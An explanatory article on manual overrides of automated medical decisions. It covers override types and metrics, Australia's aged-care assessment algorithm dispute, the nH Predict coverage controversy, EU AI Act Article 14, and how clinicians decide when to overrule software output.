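# Manual overrides of automated medical decisions: when to correct a system's output and how to audit the correction

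## What an override is and where it happens

A manual override of an automated medical decision is a person's decision to reject, replace or disregard a computer system's output for a patient. That output may be a diagnosis, a score, an alert, a classification or a draft. Hospitals routinely use such systems to label the rhythms in heart tracings, release blood results, mark suspicious areas on scans, warn prescribers about drug combinations and draft consultation notes.

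An automated medical decision is a judgement about a patient that software produces without help, whether or not a person must then approve it. This definition follows *CPT Appendix S*, which uses "automated" only for the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the set of codes that describes medical services in the United States.

### Advisory and binding outputs

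An output is advisory if a person may set it aside, and binding if it takes effect whatever the person at the point of care thinks. Much software falls between the two, and the practical question is then what happens when nobody acts. In May 2026 the panel that edits CPT revised its categories, which now include three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional implements or rejects it. At Level II, an action will go ahead unless someone stops it, and the software has to give them a reasonable opportunity to do so, for example by showing an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues until someone intervenes.

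None of these levels is strictly binding, since a physician can halt even Level III. But if nobody responds, the output is rejected or delayed at Level I and accepted at the other two, so an override at those two levels depends on somebody watching. When an output is binding, the person at the point of care can object or ask someone with more authority to change it, but can't override it themselves. The next section discusses the dispute over whether this restriction is acceptable in Australia's aged-care algorithm.

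A single system can both advise staff and act on its own. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a laboratory's software (LIS stands for laboratory information system) that checks every test against 11 categories of rule. It marks tests that pass in green and tests that fail in red, with the reason for the failure beside them. The software automatically sends out reports with a green barcode, but a red barcode only warns the staff, who decide what to do.

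The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026, will require providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to be classed as high-risk. In the United States, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets them review the basis of each recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses a scan or a heart tracing is still regulated as a device, even if the doctor is free to reject its findings.

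The FDA's condition also matters in practice, because a doctor who may override a risk score but cannot see its basis has little information for deciding when to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence, makes overriding even harder.

### Four acts under one name

People use "override" for at least four different acts, and each leaves a different trace.

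The simplest kind of override is rejecting an output before it takes effect, as when a prescriber dismisses a warning and orders the drug anyway. A well-designed system then stores the warning, the dismissal and a reason code, which the prescriber picks from a list of preset explanations. This record can still lack detail. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts, and the override reasons it collected include "other" with no explanation typed in.

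An after-the-fact correction happens once the system has released the output or someone has entered it in the record, when a colleague may already have acted on it. The record should keep both the original and the corrected version, which depends on the audit trail, the time-stamped history of changes described in a later section. If the correction overwrites the original value, nobody can later explain why a patient received a treatment based on it.

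An input edit is less direct. The person changes the data, and the system runs again and produces a different output. Suppose a dose alert depends on the patient's weight and the weight is missing, which is one of the reasons for dismissing alerts that Poly and colleagues list. A nurse can legitimately clear the alert by entering the weight. If somebody instead changes a correct weight to get rid of the alert, the new output looks the same, and only the history of the weight field would show the change. The false weight also stays in the record for the next person who calculates a dose from it.

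Last, someone can change the rule for everyone, by moving a threshold or switching off an alert. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives this job in Croatian laboratories to a named team. The team's head documents the work and appoints the person who enters the criteria, and the laboratory manager approves them. The team may decide that newborns' results should always wait for a human check. These changes need not appear in any individual patient's record, but they are recorded in the laboratory's documents and the system's settings.

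Strictly speaking, only the rejection and the correction are overrides, because an override concerns one output for one patient. An input edit achieves the same result indirectly. A rule change affects patients the person making it will never meet, and it needs a different kind of permission.

### Who acts, when, and who sees the change

In heart monitoring, an override can happen before the physician sees any results. The Zio monitor, made by iRhythm, records a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days. According to iRhythm's *Zio ECG Utilization Service (ZEUS) System Instructions for Use*, an algorithm labels the recording, and certified technicians then assess all the labels and reclassify those they think are wrong. After that, the physician receives a report of preliminary findings, which he or she can accept with a click or edit before signing. The manual's list of the report's contents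 doesn't include the labels technicians changed, so the physician has no obvious way to tell that an override took place.

A technician can be the last person to review a system's findings. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of screening for a common irregular heart rhythm, iRhythm's technicians classified the candidate findings, and the study team in Oxford did not reread them. Family doctors could order further tests, but the trial did not require any to confirm a diagnosis.

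Laboratories put the human check at a different point. Under the Croatian recommendations, a result goes out automatically only if it passes every rule. A result that falls outside the set range, or differs too much from the patient's previous value, waits for a member of staff to review it. Results that need urgent medical attention never go out automatically. Staff validate them by hand and report them to the clinician at once. Where the system releases results in real time, Rimac and colleagues also want a way to stop the release at any moment. Ward staff see the final result but usually don't see that it was delayed. If the laboratory discovers an error after release, such as two swapped samples, its staff have to issue a corrected report and make sure the clinician has noticed it, since treatment may have begun on the basis of the first report.

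At Ashby General, an invented hospital, software flags head scans that seem to show bleeding in the brain. A radiologist opens a flagged scan, decides that the bright spot is a harmless calcium deposit, and reports no bleeding. She overrides the flag before writing her report. The doctor who ordered the scan reads that report and may never learn about the flag unless she mentions it or the hospital's software displays it.

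Prescribers override drug alerts while writing the order, often within seconds. The order then looks like any other to the nurse who gives the drug. A pharmacist who checks the order may also see the alert, depending on how the hospital has set up its system.

Overrides are hardest to identify in drafted notes. Software turns a recorded consultation into text, and the doctor deletes a symptom the patient never mentioned, adds an allergy the draft left out, and signs. Later readers see only the signed text. If the system discards the draft, nobody can tell which sentences the doctor corrected and which of the draft's errors the doctor missed. The doctor also doesn't press an "override" button, so anyone counting overrides must first decide which edits are corrections and which are stylistic.

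### Measuring the outputs and the overrides

Ashby General's software reads 1,000 head scans in a month. In 100 of them the patient really has a bleed. This is what the software and the radiologists do:

| Patient and output | Scans | Overridden | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, flagged (output right) | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Bleed, not flagged (output wrong) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No bleed, flagged (output wrong) | 60 | 55 | 5 |
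| No bleed, not flagged (output right) | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. A false positive is a flag for a finding that is not there, and Ashby has 60 of them. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 150, or 60%.

The override rate is the share of outputs that people override, which here is 65 of 1,000, or 6.5%. Among flags alone, the rate is 40%, because radiologists dismiss 60 of the 150. Comparing two hospitals' override rates therefore requires first checking which denominator each used. The drug-alert studies count only occasions when an alert fired, and Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% in those studies. The comparable figure for Ashby is 40%.

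Neither figure shows whether the radiologists were right. Five of their 65 overrides were false overrides, meaning that the output had been correct. They also let ten wrong outputs stand; these were missed overrides. The radiologists cut the false positives from 60 to 5, but ten patients still went home with an unreported bleed. The software alone would have missed the same number, though not all the same patients.

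Ashby's numbers are invented, but real heart-monitor data are somewhat similar. iRhythm tested its algorithm's labels before technicians had reviewed them. For fast or abnormal rhythms arising in the lower chambers of the heart, the algorithm had a sensitivity of 89% and a positive predictive value of 68%, so about one such label in three was wrong and needed correcting. The company had included more arrhythmias in the test set than ordinary patients have, so the share of wrong labels would probably be larger among ordinary patients.

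*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared technicians' corrected readings with those of a newer AI model. The recordings came from 14,606 American patients, and 167 technicians had already analysed them with the help of an older algorithm. The technicians had reviewed each recording in full, verified every event the algorithm detected and relabelled the noise. The researchers ran the newer model on the same recordings and had panels of cardiologists judge a sample of the findings. For dangerous arrhythmias, the technicians' sensitivity was 80.3% and the new model's was 98.6%. The technicians raised fewer false alarms, about 5 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 12 for the model.

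At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medicalgorithmics, which makes the model, and the study could not count arrhythmias that both the technicians and the model missed. A more important limit for overrides is that the technicians started from a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have improved the new model's labels or made them worse. The study does give reason to doubt that a human check catches what the software missed. Checking an existing label is much easier than finding a missing one in two weeks of heartbeats.

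### Random and systemic errors

Scanner 3, one of several at Ashby, took 200 of the month's 1,000 scans but accounted for 40 of the 60 false flags. If false flags were spread evenly across scans, it would have accounted for about 12.

A random error affects one output and is not especially likely to recur, while a systemic error comes from a fault that makes the system wrong in the same way for many patients. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* lists laboratory problems of both kinds, including a clotted sample, which spoils one patient's result, and a failed calibration, which can shift the results of everyone whose blood goes through that analyser. The cluster at scanner 3 looks systemic, but a single dismissed flag would never have shown this, because a false flag from scanner 3 looks like any other to the radiologist who dismisses it.

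Her correction changes one patient's report but doesn't fix whatever is wrong between the software and the scanner, so next month there will be some 40 more false flags to dismiss. A filing on the Zio system that Innolitics republishes describes a similar arrangement, in which technicians can see software anomalies and correct them by hand as they review each recording. This protects patients as long as every technician catches every instance. It also hides the fault from the people downstream, who receive clean reports and have no reason to complain. Correcting today's output doesn't help patients whose data the system processed before anyone noticed the fault.

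Repair means changing whatever produces the error, whether that is the code, a calibration, a threshold or a data feed. For example, if a dose alert needs the patient's weight but the hospital's system never sends weights to the alert software, prescribers can correctly dismiss the alert every time, and it will still keep appearing until someone fixes the data feed.

### Setting aside an output that is right

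Prescribers sometimes override an alert for reasons other than error. In the review by Poly and colleagues, some prescribers dismissed drug alerts because they reported that the allergy information in the patient's record was inaccurate. Another listed reason is that the computer had misread the prescription. The alert was wrong in both cases. Other prescribers judged that the drug's benefit outweighed its risk, so they may have knowingly overridden an accurate alert.

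A patient's wishes can also lead a doctor to override a correct output. Suppose software correctly identifies an irregular rhythm and recommends a blood thinner, but the patient, who understands the risk of stroke, refuses because she fears bleeding more. Her doctor disregards the recommendation. By the definition alone, this is a false override because the output was right. But nobody has made a mistake, and reviewers could well judge the override appropriate, meaning clinically justified under their criteria. A hospital that counts false overrides needs to list cases like hers separately, because an override can be justified even when the output was correct. If the doctor records "output wrong" because it is the nearest option on the list, the people who maintain the software will look for a fault that does not exist.

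## Who should be allowed to override

A hospital or government that adopts an automated system has to decide who may override its outputs and how difficult overriding them should be. The options range from letting whoever is treating the patient override freely to making the output binding, so that the patient can only appeal afterwards. Institutions often mix these approaches. For example, Ashby General could let radiologists dismiss a bleeding flag on their own judgement but have a committee set the flag's threshold.

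### Levels of override authority

Under free override, the clinician can set aside the output without explaining why. This is fast, and it lets the clinician use facts that the system never receives. If outputs had been binding at Ashby, all 70 of the software's errors that month (60 false flags and 10 missed bleeds) would have gone into patients' reports. With radiologists free to override, 15 wrong results remained, including five that the radiologists had caused. The example is set up so that Ashby's radiologists override well. Real clinicians may do worse, and the next section covers that evidence.

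An institution can leave the decision with the same person but ask for a reason, either a code from a list or a typed sentence. This takes the clinician a few seconds and creates a record the institution can study later. It does very little to restrain overrides, since someone in a hurry can pick the nearest code.

Second-person approval requires a colleague to agree before an override takes effect. At Ashby, a second radiologist would review 65 scans a month and, at best, catch the five bleeds that the first radiologist had wrongly dismissed. She would never see the ten wrong outputs that the first radiologist accepted, because nobody asked to override them. She might also block some of the 60 correct overrides, and she would delay reports on patients who may be bleeding. Approval makes more sense where a wrong override does lasting damage and a delay of a few hours does little harm.

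With escalation, staff at the point of care can't change the output but can refer the case to a panel or central team that can. A small team is more likely than hundreds of scattered staff to treat similar cases the same way and to notice when the same complaint keeps coming up. But a referral takes work, so busy staff may send only the worst cases, and the output usually stands until the case is decided.

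The most restrictive arrangement is appeal only, in which staff must accept the output and any objection must come afterwards from the patient or family. This relies on the affected person recognising that something is wrong. The ten Ashby patients with unflagged bleeds would go home not knowing there was anything to appeal. Someone who receives a letter setting their level of home care at least knows the level, but may be too frail or confused to contest it.

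Limits on overriding are easiest to defend when the system allocates money or places. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, but if assessors can adjust the result, the help depends partly on who the assessor is and how forcefully the family argues. An upward adjustment also costs money or moves someone else down a queue, and whoever loses out is not there to object. Correcting the report on one patient's head scan, by contrast, takes nothing from other patients.

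Discretion matters most when the system lacks relevant facts. Suppose a form doesn't ask whether the daughter who does all the lifting is about to move away. Two people with identical answers may then have quite different needs, and giving them identical help is unfair. An assessor who knows something the form left out has a good reason to override the result, but consistency rules exist to restrain assessors who have the same facts and weigh them more generously. Reviewers can only tell these cases apart later if the assessor had to write the missing fact down, which is a good argument for requiring a reason wherever money is at stake.

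### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded home care an older Australian receives, and the assessor who meets that person can't change the result. The programme, Support at Home, has eight levels of ongoing funding. The highest was worth about A$78,000 a year when the programme began.

A trained assessor visits or phones the older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The next steps appear in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of emails and briefings that the department released under freedom-of-information law. The assessor uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, as the case requires. The algorithm then works through the answers in three layers:

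- what the person can and can't do;
- how far existing help already meets those needs;
- "compounding factors", meaning complications that set the person apart from others with similar abilities and similar help.

The result is one of the eight levels, a place in a separate home-support programme, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home. An official noted in October 2025 that the Aged Care Rules include the first two layers but not the regression equations behind the third. A family therefore could not have worked out the level from the published law.

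Assessors had expected that they could correct the result. Early guidance from the department promised them an override function, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the finished system betrayed the group's intentions. A Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The government delivered that budget in May 2024, almost a year and a half before the tool's launch.

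On the eve of the launch, the department published a new edition of the assessment manual and told assessment organisations that it was limiting use of the override function. It called the change a clarification. The function stayed in the software, and assessors still had to give a reason for using it. They could use it to recommend short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care, but not to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The department said it would monitor overrides from 1 November and raise improper ones with the organisations as part of managing their contracts, taking a "supportive and educational approach" at first. It made no exception for First Nations people, but pointed assessors to culturally appropriate tests for them within the tool.

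In Australia, a decision on the amount of ongoing care could be changed only after it was issued. The older person or a registered supporter could ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the notice. If the assessment contained an error, the assessment delegate, the official who had approved the level of care, could request a correction within 42 days.

### The department's reasons

One of the department's reasons was legal. The Aged Care Act requires officials to set levels according to criteria in the Rules, and the department read rule 81-10 as allowing only the algorithm's level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that this rule never mentions overrides, and said nobody had suggested to the committee that scrutinises such rules, on which he sits, that guidelines would forbid them. Both could be right, because a rule that fixes the criteria for every level can exclude discretion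 without mentioning it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result. But the government had written the rule, so the legal argument explains why assessors had to comply in November 2025 without showing that the rule was a good one.

The department's main argument was that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. A fixed algorithm guarantees the same level for the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person, so some of the variation that worried the department can remain.

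The department relied on its data to argue that the algorithm was accurate. Its talking points for staff included the question of how anyone could know the algorithm would give the correct outcome. The suggested answer began by saying that the department had built it on more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the trial data, and the review was much more cautious than the talking points.

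Taylor Fry examined whether the 22,002 assessments were complete, valid and free of bias, but not the modelling that would turn them into funding levels. Several tests had hardly any data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because the others had not met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the memory and cognition tests until the department reminded them halfway through the trial. The reviewers mainly assessed whether the data were fit for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and they thought it prudent to run it that way for a period before it determined anyone's funding. They did not assess whether it would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker", which was outside their scope. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

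The review therefore left open the question that the government then settled by dropping the override. Both the review and that decision date from the year after the trial. Because the review left the question open, the 22,002 assessments can't serve as evidence that removing the human was safe, though this doesn't show that removing the human was wrong.

### 989 requests for review

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests to review decisions made with the tool, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. It had finalised 606 of them, with these outcomes, which Liao reported:

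| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |
| Finalised | 606 |

In this table, reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed, or 59%. This is not a reliable estimate of the error rate across all decisions, because the 224 cases are far from a random sample. People choose whether to ask for a review, and those who think their level is too low have a strong reason to ask, while those who got more than they needed have none.

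Dividing the 132 changed decisions by all assessments doesn't give the error rate either. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed roughly 117,000 between November and early June, and 132 is about 0.1% of that. This would be the error rate only if everyone with a wrong level had asked for a review and received an answer. Many older people don't know they can ask, or are too ill to, and 383 requests were still waiting.

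The outcomes are also ambiguous. A reviewer may change a level because the assessor entered something wrongly or because new information has arrived, neither of which is an error by the algorithm. An affirmed decision may only mean that the algorithm followed its rules, even if those rules undervalue a condition. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of assessments and have clinicians judge each one without seeing the algorithm's level.

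The rise from 170 to 989 is harder to dismiss, especially since the larger figure covers only seven months. It shows more open disagreement, though not necessarily more errors. When assessors can't settle an objection during the assessment, families have to make a formal request, so a ban on overrides would increase the number even if the algorithm were as accurate as the people it replaced. Publicity probably added to it. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected about 150 reports of wrong outcomes by July, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, but those reports don't show how common wrong outcomes are either.

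The government did act on motor neurone disease, which can leave a person unable to walk, speak and swallow within a few years. The tool had repeatedly underrated the disease's urgency, so on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with that diagnosis. This changes the rule for only one disease, so it doesn't help someone with an equally fast but rarer illness, whose assessor still can't override the result.

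### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it and called human oversight essential to protecting older people. Anderson published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", which contradicts the department's main argument.

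The ombudsman also criticised the department for not enforcing the quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations and not verifying that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in the Guardian. This weakens the case for making the algorithm's output binding, because a binding result would depend entirely on the answers entered, and the department didn't know whether qualified people were entering them.

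Anderson also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an email that it was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. The official was referring to the type of model, which is simple enough to inspect, but Anderson was referring to what outsiders could find out about it. When the official wrote, the third layer's equations were not in the Rules. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce results from it.

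He found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The department defended itself by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This explains why the department cites a large trial while Liao reports evidence to a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department had tried out the questions on thousands of people, but had not trialled the final algorithm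 under the final law.

Anderson didn't investigate whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's claim that many outcomes "were inappropriate" therefore goes beyond his investigation. He did describe complaints, including one recounted in SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite heavy needs. A complaint like hers shows what a binding priority score can do to one person, and it supports Anderson's call for an independent clinical evaluation.

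One of his ten recommendations was a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its own plan for escalating complex cases. Under that plan, which the government announced on 16 October and expects to start in January 2027, assessors will refer complex cases to the department for a decision. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027.

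### Parliament and the override bill

The Australian Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 on 2 July, sponsored by the opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor party voted against it. Under pressure from the vote, the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026).

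The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could correct results only upwards. This would protect the people most at risk from a wrong result, but every override would cost money or move someone up the queue, with no downward corrections to offset it. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June. A government that restored overrides in this form would have to raise the budget, accept longer waits or closely monitor how often assessors used the power.

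A Senate committee backed the change in November. One of the 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home is to change the law immediately to permit human intervention at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. Senators argued that the two algorithms frequently underassess people's needs. Labor's members withheld their views until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

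The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition to the minister and therefore not a neutral source, accuses the government of blocking it there. The committee's request for a change in the law suggests that the bill had not advanced by November.

The government and its critics now agree that a person should be able to correct some results, but they disagree about who that should be and how exceptional the case must be. The bill would give the power to the assessor who has met the older person, while the government would keep it in the department. The department's plan should produce more uniform decisions, but it adds a delay that matters a great deal to someone with a fast-moving disease. A workable compromise would let assessors override with a written reason and have the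 department check a sample afterwards. The tool already prompts assessors for a reason when they recommend residential care, so the software would need little change.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

An assessor who can't change the result can still change the answers that produce it. Liao makes this point about the escalation pathway, under which assessors may alter the system's inputs but the algorithm still determines the funding. Adding a recent fall that the form left out is proper.

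A ban on overrides can lead assessors to change their answers to get a better result, particularly when those answers are matters of degree. Suppose a man can dress himself on good days, and the tool returns a level that his assessor thinks is far too low. If she can override the tool, she can leave the answer alone and record why the level is wrong. If she can't, she has to either accept the level or falsely record that he can't dress himself.

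If assessors take the second option, the record shows no override, and they appear to agree perfectly with the algorithm. The department plans to refine the algorithm by watching its outcomes, so it would be learning from distorted data. This also weakens the equity argument, because clients of scrupulous assessors would receive less than clients of flexible ones.

It is unclear whether this happens in Australia. The monitoring the department announced covers the override function, where an edited answer wouldn't appear, and press coverage of the Ombudsman's report mentions no such case. The department could look for it by comparing first and final answers in assessments where the level rose between the two, and by checking whether scores cluster just above the cut-offs between levels.

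Better evidence comes from other settings. For *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (2000), Wynia, Cummins and colleagues surveyed 720 American doctors about getting insurers to cover care. In the previous year, 39% said they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed the billing diagnosis or reported symptoms that the patient didn't have. German liver transplantation is a closer parallel because a formula ranks patients by how ill they are. After a scandal broke in 2012, auditors found that several centres had submitted false data, including records of dialysis that never took place, which raised their patients' scores. Both cases show that people in conscientious professions sometimes falsify patient information, but neither shows how common this is among aged-care assessors.

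### Length-of-stay predictions and coverage denials in the United States

The dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that American health insurers used in Medicare Advantage, concerns staff who were formally free to disagree with it. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the public programme for older Americans. The software compares a patient with earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020.

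Many claims about nH Predict remain unproven. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth relied on the tool's predictions to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary, and that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract go forward, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only the few patients who appealed, so, like the Australian 59%, it doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate.

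The firmest finding is that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee reported this in October 2024, using the company's own records. The figures cover denials in general and don't show that nH Predict caused the rise.

In 2023, Ross and Herman reported for the news site STAT that, according to former employees, managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who strayed from it risked discipline. If so, the officially advisory output was nearly binding in practice, because an institution that penalises people for overriding a system has in effect withdrawn their authority to do so.

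American rules focus on denials of care. When a Medicare Advantage insurer intends to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must first review the refusal. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but could not end a patient's care based on that prediction alone. California has gone further since January 2025, allowing only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care on grounds of medical necessity. None of these rules stops software from approving a request by itself. They require a human decision only where an error would deprive the patient of care, which is also the kind of error that Australia's override bill targets.

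### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override high-risk systems, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits and health services. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

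A European version of the Australian tool might fall under the December 2027 date if it counted as AI under the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the IAT's algorithm "rules-based", but the algorithm's third layer uses regression equations, so lawyers could argue either way.

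Article 14 also leaves the choice of overseer largely to the organisation using the system. The organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they need not be the people who treat or visit the patient. A health ministry could let a small central team override results and still forbid its visiting assessors to change them. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the second person checks the outputs that the first accepted. The same rule for flagged scans at Ashby would have given a second radiologist a chance to catch the five false flags that her colleague let stand.

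## When to override in a single case

A clinician with the authority to override a system still has to judge when to do so. Besides head scans, Ashby General's software reads 10,000 heart tracings a month and labels 95% of them correctly. Suppose it labels one tracing as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, but the doctor reading it thinks the rhythm is regular. She has to decide whether to trust her own reading or the software's.

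### The order of checks

The doctor should check the inputs first, since this takes seconds and may resolve the question. The tracing may belong to another patient, or a nurse may have attached the electrodes in the wrong places. A patient's tremor can also produce a jagged line that looks like an irregular rhythm. If an input is wrong, she should correct it or repeat the tracing, then run the software again. If she only overrides the label, the bad tracing stays in the record and may mislead the next reader.

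Next, she should check that the patient is within the system's intended use. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), described below, 8.7% of the women fell outside the software's criteria, for example because they had breast implants or more than the standard four images. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), 10.4% did. Both studies kept these women's images away from the software, but a hospital's system may produce an output for an unsuitable patient without warning. If Ashby's software was built for adults and the tracing comes from a child, the 95% figure doesn't apply, and the doctor should read the tracing as if there were no output.

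Some patients fall within a system's intended use but differ from most patients in its training data. Warren and colleagues studied software for which only 0.9% of the training images came from Siemens machines. On Siemens images, the share of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower with the software than with two human readers, although this difference is based on only 35 cancers and could be due to chance. A doctor who knows of such a weakness has some reason to trust the output less, but not to ignore it.

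She should then ask what information she has that the system lacks. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies overrides by their cause. The scheme comes from a health-technology company and has no published results yet, but it is useful for checking her own motives. Sometimes the clinician has a fact that the software never received, such as a patient's admission that he has stopped taking his tablets. In other cases, she has the same facts but weighs them differently. She may also agree with a recommendation but lack the time to carry it out, or be bound by a clinic rule that forbids it. Or she may reject a treatment because she has never started a patient on it. If time, rules or inexperience are the real reason, the output may well be right, and referring the patient to another clinician may help more than changing the recommendation.

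If the doctor is still unsure and the patient can wait, she should get another test or a second reader. Repeating a heart tracing takes a few minutes. A test is worth the delay only if one of its possible results would change what she does. If the patient can't wait, she should act on whichever answer would do less harm if wrong, and keep checking while treatment begins.

She can then accept the label, replace it, or reject it and report the rhythm as uncertain. Reporting uncertainty is legitimate when she has good evidence that the label is wrong but little evidence for any particular alternative.

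### Meehl's broken leg

The classic argument for overriding a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl imagined an equation that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, because the equation doesn't account for broken legs and this one will almost certainly keep him at home.

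The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify, is missing from the formula and nearly settles the question by itself. Most reasons for overriding are weaker. A doctor may feel that a patient doesn't look ill enough for his risk score, but she can't easily verify that impression, and plenty of patients who looked well have turned out to be seriously ill. She may also lower the score because the patient is young, but if the formula already includes age, she is counting his youth twice.

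Clinicians sometimes know a decisive fact about a patient that an algorithm doesn't consider. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, needs frequent dose changes based on the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. A low INR normally calls for more warfarin, and a high INR for less. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* reports that some clinicians cut the dose sharply when the INR was below 1.5, and others raised it substantially when the INR was above 3.5. When the researchers reviewed these cases, they found that the clinicians had temporarily stopped the drug and later resumed it, because of an extreme INR or an event such as emergency surgery. The simple algorithm used for comparison considered only the INR, so it could not have allowed for the surgery.

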